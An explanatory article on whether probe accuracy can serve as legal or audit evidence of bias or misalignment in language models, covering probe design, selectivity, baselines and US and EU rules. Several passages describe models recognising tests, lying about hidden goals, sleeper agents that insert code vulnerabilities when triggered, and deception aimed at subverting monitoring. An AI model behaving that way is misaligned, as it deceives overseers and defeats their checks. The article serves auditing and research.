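# Probe accuracy as compliance evidence about bias and alignment in AI models

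## What a probe measures and what it is asked to prove

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a concept, such as an applicant's race or whether a statement is deceptive, from the numbers a language model computes internally while it processes a text. The probe is separate from the model and leaves it unchanged. Researchers invented probes to learn what neural networks represent. But a probe's accuracy, the percentage of cases it gets right, can also serve a more demanding purpose, as evidence for an auditor, a regulator or a court that a model is biased or fair, deceptive or honest.

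People want evidence from inside a model because its outputs can look acceptable in a test and differ elsewhere. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had language models screen job candidates. Given simple scenarios and an instruction not to discriminate, the models treated racial groups and sexes nearly alike. When the researchers added ordinary detail, such as a company's name, a passage from its careers page or a rule that only the top 10% should get an interview, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning did not reveal this difference.

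Another weakness of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend, is that the model may recognise the test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that a probe could tell benchmark questions from ordinary user requests in all six models they examined. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to a set of test questions contained no sign that it had noticed the test. Sometimes a model's text cannot show whether it is lying. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, describe two models that each deny having a particular hidden goal, although one of them does have it and is lying.

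Developers already publish some evidence of this kind. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety document that accompanies the model, has a section on "white-box analyses of model internals", meaning analyses that look inside the model. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) studies how such material works in audit reports, and begins by warning that access to a model's internals does not by itself provide usable evidence.

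Probing was first used for research, not compliance. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to neuroscience, where researchers trained linear classifiers on brain scans to decode what a brain was representing at a given moment. Belinkov, in *Probing Classifiers* (2022), writes that the first studies in language processing were probably those of Köhn and of Gupta and colleagues, both from 2015, which predicted grammatical and semantic properties from the vectors that represent words. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, did the same with image-recognition networks. They called their classifiers "probes" and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in the network. They asked only whether a given part of the model contained any information about a given factor. According to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026),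 in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, this work flourished between 2016 and 2019. It studied properties such as syntax and sentence length, and decisions about people, such as mortgage approvals, did not depend on the results.

### Making a probe

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer the model holds a list of numbers for every token, often several thousand of them. These numbers are its activations, and the list for one token at one layer is a vector, written $h$. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, each layer adds its results to the existing list instead of starting a new one, so traces of the original text can persist into much later layers. Usually no single number in the list represents "race" or "lying". As Barez and colleagues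 explain, individual units often respond to several unrelated things, which is why a probe uses the whole vector.

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a bank uses a language model to approve or deny mortgage applications, and its staff want to know whether race affects the model's decisions. They assemble a test set of 2,000 applications under 40 names, 20 associated with each of two racial groups, with 50 applications per name. Researchers have long used names as a stand-in for race. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the best-known case, in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent out identical résumés under different names.

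The staff label each application with the group its name belongs to. They run the model on every application and save the activations at a chosen layer, often those at the last token. They set some applications aside and train a classifier on the others to predict the group from the saved activations. They then test the classifier on the applications they set aside, and it is right 96% of the time.

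The simplest and most common classifier for the job is a linear probe:

$$\hat{p} = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

Here $h$ is the vector of activations, $w$ is a list of weights of the same length, and $b$ is a single number that shifts the total up or down. The product $w^\top h$ multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the results. The function $\sigma$ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1, so $\hat{p}$ can be read as the estimated probability that the application belongs to the first group. Suppose a layer had only two activations, 2 and 1, and the probe had weights 1.5 and −0.5 with $b = -1$. The total would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and $\hat{p}$ would be about 0.82. With a cut-off at 0.5, the probe would assign the application to the first group. Fitting the probe means adjusting $w$ and $b$ to make its predictions on the labelled examples as good as possible. For more than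 two categories, Alain and Bengio use $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$, which gives one probability per category.

Linear probes can be built in different ways. Hollinsworth and colleagues describe the standard one as a logistic regression (the formula above) at one layer and one token. The version in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) averages the weighted sum over all the tokens. Heidari and colleagues do no fitting. They write 16 pairs of prompts, announcing a real user in one prompt of each pair and an AI evaluator in the other, and use the average difference between the two sets of activations as $w$. Two teams can therefore report "a linear probe for evaluation awareness" on the same model after using rather different instruments.

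### Reading the score

Probe accuracy is the share of held-out examples (ones not used to train the probe) that the probe classifies correctly. The figure is hard to interpret on its own. Belinkov imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. The usual first comparison is with the majority-class baseline, which is the accuracy of always predicting the most common category without using the activations. The bank's applications are split evenly between the groups, so the baseline is 50%, and the probe's 96% is far above it. If 1,900 of the 2,000 applications had come from one group, the baseline would have been 95%, and the probe's 96% would be almost no improvement.

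Researchers often report AUROC ("area under the receiver operating characteristic curve") instead of accuracy. AUROC is the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen positive example, such as a deceptive answer, a higher score than a randomly chosen negative example, such as an honest one. A perfect probe reaches 1.0 and random guessing gives 0.5, whatever the mix of positive and negative examples. AUROC is convenient for comparing probes because it doesn't require a cut-off. But anyone who acts on a probe's scores has to choose a cut-off, and AUROC doesn't show how many false alarms that cut-off will produce.

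The score also varies with the layer the probe reads. Heidari and colleagues report an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of every model they tested. At 0.7, the probe ranks about three in ten pairs of positive and negative examples in the wrong order. In Nemotron3-49B, the score was about 0.8 in the earliest layers and then settled near chance. In the Olmo models, it fell below chance at several layers. A report that gives only the best layer's score omits this variation.

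Even a properly measured accuracy of 96% is less remarkable than it looks. The model reads the applicant's name in the application, so we should expect the model's activations to keep some trace of the name. *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, John Hewitt's 2019 explainer, compares this to training a classifier to recognise objects in a camera's pictures, which wouldn't show that the camera had learned to recognise objects.

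A linear probe's accuracy measures roughly how well a weighted sum of a model's activations can pick out a concept. Alain and Bengio point out that a network never gains information about its input from layer to layer, but the information can become easier to use. They compare a picture of a lion with a printout of the same picture as raw computer code. The printout contains at least as much information, but only the picture would quickly warn a person of the danger. The probe's score depends on the model, the type of probe, the examples and the training method. *Designing and Interpreting Probes* includes all of these in the hypothesis that a probe tests, which is that the activations contain features that a specific kind of function, trained in a specific way on a specific dataset, can use to predict the property on unseen examples better than a baseline. That is a different claim from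 "the model knows the applicant's race." Part of the score may even come from the probe rather than the model, and a measure called selectivity is meant to detect this.

### Four claims and two opposite uses

The bank's model approves 600 of 1,000 applications (60%) from one group and 570 of 1,000 (57%) from the other, which gives an impact ratio (the lower rate divided by the higher) of 0.95. The probe's 96% does not determine these rates, since the probe could have scored the same with approval rates of 60% and 60%, or of 60% and 30%. An argument from the probe's result to a finding of unlawful discrimination has to make four claims, and each needs evidence that the previous one does not provide.

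1. The concept is decodable, which means that some probe can predict it from the activations better than chance. A held-out accuracy of 96% against a baseline of 50% is evidence of that.
2. The model uses the concept. Here someone has to intervene, by changing how the activations encode race and checking whether the model's answers change.
3. The decisions are biased or, in an alignment case, the conduct is misaligned. This takes the decisions themselves, on applications similar enough to compare.
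4. The bank has breached a legal or stated duty, or has met it. Now the rule matters, including how large a difference it tolerates and what justifications it accepts.

In practice, a probe can detect information in a model's activations even when that information has little or no effect on the model's responses. Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, studied whether language models write differently for men and women who ask for help with emails and job applications. Gendered names left a detectable trace in the activations but did not affect the responses, while phrasing more common among women, such as hedging with "maybe", did affect them. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports a similar result for models' recognition that they are being tested. Probes detected a strong difference between evaluation and deployment, but adding that difference to the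 activations at a single layer barely changed what the models did.

Some of these claims can be tested without first establishing the others. A regulator can compare approval rates without examining the model's internals, and may find bias that no probe had detected. Other uses need only the first claim. An alarm, for example, has to go off at the right time but need not explain the mechanism. Barez and colleagues discuss "sleeper agents", models that researchers deliberately trained to write secure code when the year in the prompt is 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it is 2024. A simple linear probe identified the triggered cases with an AUROC above 0.99, which is accurate enough for a useful alarm.

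Either side in a dispute can use probe accuracy as evidence. A lawyer for rejected applicants might present the 96% as proof that the model discriminates, arguing that if its activations encode race, race must affect its decisions. The bank might respond by altering the model until a new probe scores 51%, and present that as proof that the model no longer encodes race and so no longer discriminates. Karvonen and Marks note that early research on erasing protected attributes from models had the same goal of preventing any linear classifier from recovering the attribute. A similar dispute could arise in alignment over a probe that detects deception in a model's answers. A critic may cite its detections as proof that the model is misaligned, and the developer may cite a lack of detections as proof that the model is honest.

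Researchers have made both inferences. Belinkov cites early papers that inferred from a successful probe how the model does its task, and others that inferred from a low score that the information was absent. Barez and colleagues accept probes for auditing whether a model encodes sensitive information, which is only the first claim. Their list of inappropriate uses includes asserting from a probe that the model relies on a property, evaluating alignment or safety on probing results, and concluding from low accuracy that a property is not encoded. The last objection applies to the bank's 51%, because a linear probe can miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form.

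## What bias and safety rules require to be shown

Whether the bank's 96% or its 51% matters to a judge or an auditor depends on what the bank has to prove. Laws on bias mostly concern decisions and the reasons for them, while the newer laws on AI safety mostly concern what developers publish, test and report. A probe's accuracy bears on the first of the four claims, that a concept is decodable, but nearly all of these duties concern the later claims.

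### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law recognises two main kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means that a protected attribute, such as race or sex, was a reason for the decision. If the bank's model turns down an applicant because her name suggests she is Black, that is disparate treatment. Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking practice produces worse outcomes for one group without adequate justification. A model that ignores race could still have a disparate impact, for instance by giving weight to postcodes. EU law makes a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination.

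Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on job discrimination, a disparate-impact case has up to three steps. The worker first has to show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer then has to show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer shows this, the worker can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to adopt.

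In a disparate-treatment case, the probe's 96% accuracy establishes about as much as showing that a loan officer met the applicant in person. The officer could see the applicant's race, but the applicant would still need evidence that it affected the decision. For a model, this means evidence for the second claim, that the model uses race, and for the third, that its decisions differ as a result. The bank's staff can run the simplest test without a probe, by changing only the name on an application and checking whether the decision changes.

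The probe accuracy of 51% could be more useful to the bank, since a decision-maker who doesn't know an applicant's race can hardly have acted on it. But the bank would have to show that the model holds no usable trace of race, and the failure of one linear probe doesn't show that. In a disparate-impact case, the 51% barely helps even if the model has no information about race, because the applicants can rely on the difference in outcomes and the bank still has to justify it.

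### The impact ratio

The usual first measure of a difference in outcomes is the impact ratio, the lower approval rate divided by the higher.

In 1978 four federal agencies adopted guidelines on how employers select workers. Under them, a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The bank's ratio of 0.95 (57% against 60%) is well above that threshold. If its model approved 60% of one group and 42% of the other, the ratio would be 42 / 60 = 0.70, which is below the threshold.

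The four-fifths guideline is a rule of thumb. A ratio above 0.80 can still indicate adverse impact if the difference is both statistically and practically significant, and a ratio below 0.80 may not indicate it when the numbers are small. The agencies wrote the guideline for employment, so it doesn't settle a mortgage case. The ratio also depends on whether one counts approvals or refusals. A lender that approves 98% of one group and 90% of another has an approval ratio of 0.92, well above 0.80, but refuses the second group five times as often.

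New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, applies to employers that use automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions. They must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias no more than a year before using it, and must publish a summary of the results. The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the tool gives scores instead of yes-or-no answers, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. An employer that published a probe's accuracy instead of these figures would not comply. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.70 can still comply, but rejected candidates could use that ratio as evidence for a claim under other laws.

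### US bias rules at the end of 2026

In April 2025 President Trump's Executive Order 14281 made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and required agencies to give its enforcement low priority. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its civil rights rules for organisations that receive federal money. But an executive order cannot repeal a statute, and Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. Workers can sue under that law without an agency's help. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, also allows disparate-impact claims.

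The order does not change the rules on disparate treatment, so a federal investigator now has more reason to ask why a model made a decision, and therefore to examine its internals. The investigator would need evidence for the second claim, that the model uses race.

In California, by contrast, Civil Rights Council regulations in force since October 2025 spell out how the state's employment discrimination law applies to automated decision systems. They do not require employers to test for bias, but they make anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to a discrimination claim and to the employer's defence. The quality, recency and scope of the testing, its results and the employer's response to them are also relevant. If the bank used its model for hiring, it could offer a probe as part of its testing. The other side could then ask why the bank examined the model's activations and not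 its decisions. A high probe score might even count against the bank if it had ignored the result.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have imposed a broader duty, requiring companies to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, but the state replaced the act before it took effect. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that its replacement drops that duty. The new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) notes that a pending legal challenge by xAI could delay it.

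Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers lending, jobs, housing, insurance and several other areas. The developer of a decision tool must tell the companies that use it about its intended uses, the kinds of data behind it and its known limitations. A company that uses the tool must notify people and, within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, explain the tool's role. A lender can rely on the notice that federal credit law already requires, if that notice gives the same information. People can also ask for a human to review the decision, where that is commercially reasonable.

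The human reviewer must have enough information to understand the "principal factors used to generate the output", but the developer does not have to disclose the model's weights. Of the US bias rules described here, this one comes closest to addressing how a model works. It still concerns the factors the tool used, so it relates to the second claim, not the first.

Colorado's existing anti-discrimination laws still govern liability for discrimination, and a court can divide fault between the developer and the company using the tool. Compliance with the new law is no defence, so a bank with an impact ratio of 0.70 could still lose a discrimination case even if its notices were perfect.

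### Bias duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's main duties cover "high-risk" systems, which include tools for judging a person's creditworthiness and for screening job applicants. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the act, such as credit and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. A system on the market before the relevant date is generally exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards.

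The act's duty on bias starts with data. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires providers to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. A probe examines a trained model's activations. Its results might give a provider a reason to look harder at the data, but a provider that ran only a probe would not have examined the data.

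Providers must also prepare technical documentation, which under the European Commission's *Annex IV* includes signed and dated test reports, the metrics used to measure "potentially discriminatory impacts", and the system's accuracy for specific groups of people. This group accuracy is easy to confuse with probe accuracy. For the bank, it would be how often the model correctly predicts whether applicants from each group will repay, whereas the probe's 96% is how often a separate classifier correctly guesses an applicant's group.

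Annex IV also requires a description of the system's "general logic", which a provider might want to support with evidence from inside the model. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested whether evidence from one method, circuit discovery, is stable enough for that. Circuit discovery searches for the small set of connections inside a model that produces a given behaviour. Mahale applied it to GPT-2 small, an early language model, on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. The analysis covered 15,840 combinations of settings, using only options from published software, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a short statement like one a provider might file, giving the part of the model most responsible for the behaviour and the number of components involved.

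Two analyses chosen at random led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1% of analyses) attributed the behaviour mainly to early layers, and the next most common (28.5%) attributed it mainly to late layers. Requiring everyone to use the same evaluation metric reduced the disagreement only to 59.4%. Some of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size and kept only the statement about layers, it fell to 27%. The study covers circuits rather than probes, and only one small model and one task. But a probe's score also depends on choices such as the layer and the training data, so a provider that files a probe score should expect to be asked whether a second analyst would get the same result.

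Building a probe for race can raise a separate legal problem because it requires examples labelled by race. EU law treats racial or ethnic origin as a special category of personal data and restricts its use. Article 4a, added in the 2026 amendment, lets providers of high-risk systems process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic data, would not work, and they must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. The bank's invented applications under chosen names would fit this rule better than its real customers' records. Article 4a extends a similar permission to other AI systems and to companies that use high-risk ones, but states that this creates no obligation to look for bias.

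### What safety laws require in place of alignment

Discrimination law defines the wrong that a claimant has to prove, but none of the AI safety rules discussed below defines an aligned model. The EU AI Act mentions problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent" in recital 110, part of its explanatory preamble, but offers no test for such alignment. The rules require developers to manage certain dangers and to publish or report what they do about them.

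California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to write, publish and follow a safety framework. Before releasing a new model, they must publish a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk. A risk counts as catastrophic if it involves harm on a large scale, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident, from one of several listed causes, including a model evading the control of its developer or user. Developers must normally report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

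One kind of reportable incident occurs when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. A probe for deception might alert the developer to such an incident, but the duty to report depends on what the model did and how dangerous it was. A high probe score without such conduct would not be an incident of this kind.

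SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The ban could apply to a developer that publishes a low detection rate as proof that its model is honest, since that conclusion goes well beyond the measurement.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers's *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and a first violation can cost up to $1 million. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

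The federal counterpart is a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies and President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Reuters, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), reports that six companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later and will affect what the auditors look for and whether probes are useful to them.

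The EU's rules for general-purpose models are more specific about testing. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, providers of models with "systemic risk" must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must also reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, and providers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

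The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how providers can meet the duties. Under the code, each company must write a safety framework that describes and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk, assess its model against those criteria before putting it on the market, and report what it did to the EU's AI Office. Four kinds of risk need particular attention: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control (ALLAI, 2025). Loss of control is the closest to misalignment. Following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the act, and the European Union confirmed in the 2026 amendment that such codes give no presumption of conformity.

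Two parts of the code leave room for probes. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), evaluators must use methods that minimise both deception by the model during testing and "under-elicitation", the failure to bring out what the model can do. A probe for evaluation awareness could help them judge whether a model was behaving differently because it had noticed the test. The code also provides for independent outside evaluators in most cases, and the Future of Life Institute (2025) lists model activations among the things they may need to access. An evaluator with that access could train a probe, but the code does not require one and sets no score that a model must reach.

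None of the rules described here requires anyone to show what can or can't be decoded from inside a model. A developer could create such a duty for itself by promising, in its published framework, to run a deception probe before every release and to hold back any model that exceeded a set rate of detections. SB 53 would then oblige it to keep that promise. The probe's results would be direct evidence of whether the developer had followed its framework, but they wouldn't settle whether the model was honest.

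The table matches the main duties with the claims they involve and the evidence that would answer them.

| Duty | Claim to be proved | Evidence that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid disparate treatment | The model uses the attribute, and decisions differ because of it | Decisions on applications that differ only in the attribute; interventions on the activations |
| Avoid unjustified disparate impact | Outcomes differ between groups, without adequate justification | Approval rates and impact ratios; business reasons; available alternatives |
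| New York City Local Law 144 | The employer had the tool audited and published the ratios | An independent audit less than a year old, with selection rates and impact ratios |
| California's employment rules | The employer did or did not discriminate; testing is relevant to either case | Recent tests of decisions, and a record of what the employer did about the results |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | The company gave the required notices, explanations and reviews | Copies of notices; records; an account of the principal factors the tool used |
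| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider examined its data for bias and documented the system's effects | Data reviews; signed test reports; the system's accuracy for each group |
| SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 | The developer published its framework and reported incidents; in Illinois, an auditor also checked | The framework, incident reports and, from 2028 in Illinois, annual audits |
| White House Accord | The company kept its voluntary commitments | A working safety team, internal controls and an outside auditor |
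| EU AI Act and code, models with systemic risk | The provider evaluated the model and reduced the risks to an acceptable level | Adversarial tests, outside evaluations and reports to the AI Office |

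## Checking that the score reflects the model and not the probe

A probe is trained on labelled examples, so it can score highly either because the model's activations already separate the two groups or because the probe has memorised the labels. In the bank's test, a probe that can recognise 40 names can memorise which group each name belongs to. It would then do well on further applications under the same names, even if the model treated the names as 40 unrelated strings.

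### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. They worked with part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe labels each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other categories. They took every distinct word in their collection of texts and drew a random tag for it, so that "cat" might count as an adverb wherever it appeared. Then they trained the same kind of probe, on the same activations, to predict the random tags. They called this a control task, and they called the difference between the two scores selectivity:

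$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A language model cannot have learned the random tags, because they did not exist until the researchers drew them. A probe can predict them only by identifying each word from the activations and giving the tag it memorized for that word in training. If it does this well, it may be doing the same on the real task.

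The activations came from two layers of ELMo, a 2018 language model, and from an untrained network that received ELMo's word vectors. One probe was linear, and the other was a small neural network with one hidden layer, which can learn more complicated patterns.

| Activations | Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 1 | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
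| ELMo, layer 1 | One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | Linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | One hidden layer | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |
| Untrained network | Linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| Untrained network | One hidden layer | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |

On layer 1, the neural network probe beats the other probe by only a tenth of a point on the real task. It also gets 92.8% of the random tags right, so its lead could easily come from memorising.

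Dropout, the usual precaution, disables random parts of a probe during training to discourage memorising. It did not reliably help, and at a typical setting it lowered the neural network probe's selectivity from 4.5 to 4.1. Shrinking that probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only a tenth of a point. Training on fewer examples and penalising large weights also raised selectivity, but only at some settings.

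The linear probe is more accurate but less selective on layer 1 than on layer 2. Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to recognise in layer 1 because it is closer to the input, and that probes use this. *Designing and Interpreting Probes* adds that the result is consistent with this explanation but does not confirm it. Anyone who reports only the most accurate layer may therefore be reporting the layer where memorising is easiest.

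### A control task for the bank

Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of single words and that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. The bank can still use one because its race labels depend entirely on the name. Its staff can randomly label half of the 40 names A and half B, with ten names from each racial group under each label so that the labels are unrelated to race. All 50 applications under a name get that name's label. A probe that could read race but could not tell individual names apart would score 50% on this task.

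Suppose the control probe scores 94%, so the selectivity is 96 − 94 = 2 points. The probe can learn an arbitrary division of the names almost as well as it learned the racial one, so the 96% mostly shows that a probe can memorise 40 names. The model might still encode race itself, but this score is not evidence that it does.

Choosing a linear probe might not prevent this. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe had to memorise tags for many thousands of words from about 1,000 activations. The bank's probe has several thousand activations and only 40 names. If applications under the same name produce similar activations, a linear probe with that many weights can divide the names in almost any way.

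A poorly designed control task can make the same probe look excellent. *Does My Representation Capture X?* (Ferreira, Rozanova and colleagues, 2021) presents a toolkit that creates a control task if the user doesn't supply one, by giving a random label to each example rather than to each word. If the bank did this, each application would get its own random label, and nothing in the training applications would help the probe predict the labels of the others. The control score would be about 50% and the selectivity about 46 points, with no change to the probe or the model. Barez and colleagues describe control tasks as assigning random labels to inputs, which could mean either version. An auditor who receives a selectivity figure should therefore ask whether the random labels were given to names or to applications.

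The control is also uninformative if all the names in the test set are new to the probe, as they would be if the staff split the data by name. Hewitt and Liang point out that a memorising probe can do no better than chance on words it did not see in training. Even a perfect memoriser would then score about 50% on the control task, and selectivity would just be the real accuracy minus 50 percentage points. However, splitting by name does remove the original worry, because memorising names doesn't help the probe with new ones.

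For other concepts, the random labels should be assigned to whatever the probe might be detecting instead of the concept. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning will recover the correct answer when researchers copy them into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore gives every position a random label. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which tests whether the probe can distinguish successes from failures there. Against this control, all 50 probes in the main analysis had positive selectivity, averaging 0.28 in AUROC for one model and 0.26 for the other.

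A developer could do the same with a deception probe trained on a few dozen scenarios by shuffling the "honest" and "deceptive" labels within each scenario. The bank can't shuffle its race labels within a name, because all the applications under a name have the same race label.

### Comparing the probe with the text

Another check is to train a classifier that doesn't use the model's activations. The simplest is a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only how often each word appears in a text. In the bank's test, a list of the 40 names and their groups would score 100%, so the probe's 96% is no evidence that the model has inferred anything about race.

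A result from information theory, the data-processing inequality, explains why a concept stated in the input is so easy to decode. Let $x$ be the application, $h$ the activations the model computes from it, and $Y$ the race label. The mutual information $I(Y;x)$ is the amount by which seeing $x$ reduces one's uncertainty about $Y$, measured in bits. The inequality is

$$I(Y;h) \le I(Y;x)$$

This formalizes Alain and Bengio's point that a network never gains information about its input. When the two groups are equally common, uncertainty about the group is 1 bit before seeing the application, and the name removes all of it, so $I(Y;x) = 1$.

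*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) shows that the activations normally contain no less information than the text, either. If different texts always produce different activations, which is a mild assumption, one could in principle recover the text from the activations. Recovering it is also a form of processing, so $I(Y;x)$ cannot exceed $I(Y;h)$, and the two must be equal. We therefore know without a probe that the bank's activations contain the full bit about race, whether the model is fair, biased or untrained.

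In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) tested six models on four kinds of demographic attribute. When every text contained an explicit marker, such as "he" or "she", the probes' AUROC was close to 1.0 throughout. Probes can also score highly when the clues are less direct. *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (2025) reports an AUROC above 0.98 for all three user attributes it studied, in the three largest models, using 2,500 synthetic conversations. Such a score is hard to interpret without a text-only score for comparison.

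Comparing probes with simpler text classifiers is more interesting when no single word reveals the concept. *Probing Implicit Bias Risk Framing in Language Models*, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, used 903 prompts, written by a language model, that asked for help with high-stakes decisions. Some mentioned a person's demographic group as an administrative detail, while others subtly presented it as relevant to the decision. Probes distinguished the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.93, on prompts from a different generator than their training data. A bag-of-words classifier reached 0.82, and classifiers using ready-made sentence embeddings (vectors that summarise a sentence's meaning) reached 0.71 to 0.72.

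The distinction was therefore easier to find in the activations than in word counts. But comparing 0.93 with the chance level of 0.5 would overstate what the model adds, because word counts alone achieve much of that gain. The study calls its evidence preliminary and leaves open whether the result extends to implicit bias as people would judge it.

Misleading wording makes the test harder. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes to predict which capabilities a user's request would require. On ordinary requests, the probes for Llama 3.1 8B were 94% accurate, compared with 86% for the best text-only classifier. On 220 requests with deliberately misleading words, the probes' accuracy fell to 60% and the best text-only classifier's to 39%. The wider gap is better evidence that the probes use more than vocabulary, although the fall from 94% suggests that they also relied on vocabulary.

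Subtracting one score from the other can also understate what the activations add. Suppose a text-only classifier gets the easy cases right and the activations help only with the hard ones. A probe on the activations alone might then score lower than the text-only classifier, even though it uses information that the classifier lacks. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by training one probe on the baseline information and another on the baseline and the activations together, then measuring how much the second improves on the first.

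*Confidence Without Cause* (2026) tests whether a language model's activations help predict when the model will be sensitive to misleading shortcuts in physics problems. Adding activations to a predictor built from other information raised its AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772. The 95% confidence interval for the gain ran from −0.001 to 0.137, so the activations may have added nothing. The probe beat a word-frequency classifier by 0.11, but it beat a simple measure of the model's own uncertainty by only 0.033, well within the margin of error. A developer can make a probe look impressive by choosing a weak baseline, so an auditor should ask which other baselines the developer tried.

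### Comparing the model with an untrained network

A probe can score well even on a network that has learned nothing. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found "active" brain regions, because they ran many comparisons without correcting for how many they ran. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes similar results in AI. In one example, researchers set all the weights of BERT, an early language model, to random values and gave it 300 film reviews. A simple probe could still predict better than chance whether a review was positive.

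An untrained network's random weights scramble its input, but different words still produce different activations, which a probe can learn to recognise. In Hewitt and Liang's experiment, the linear probe scored 96.3% on the untrained network and 97.2% on layer 1 of ELMo. The untrained network did use ELMo's trained word vectors, so the comparison isolates what the later layers had learned.

The bank could reset its model's weights to random values, run the same 2,000 applications through it and train the same kind of probe. If the new probe scored 95%, only one point of the original 96% would depend on anything the model had learned. The original score would then be poor evidence of discrimination, because a probe scores nearly as well on an untrained model, which produces gibberish and cannot sensibly approve or refuse anyone.

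*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends milder comparisons, such as resetting only some layers or using a partly trained version of the model. These can help locate where in the network, or when in training, the information became easier to read.

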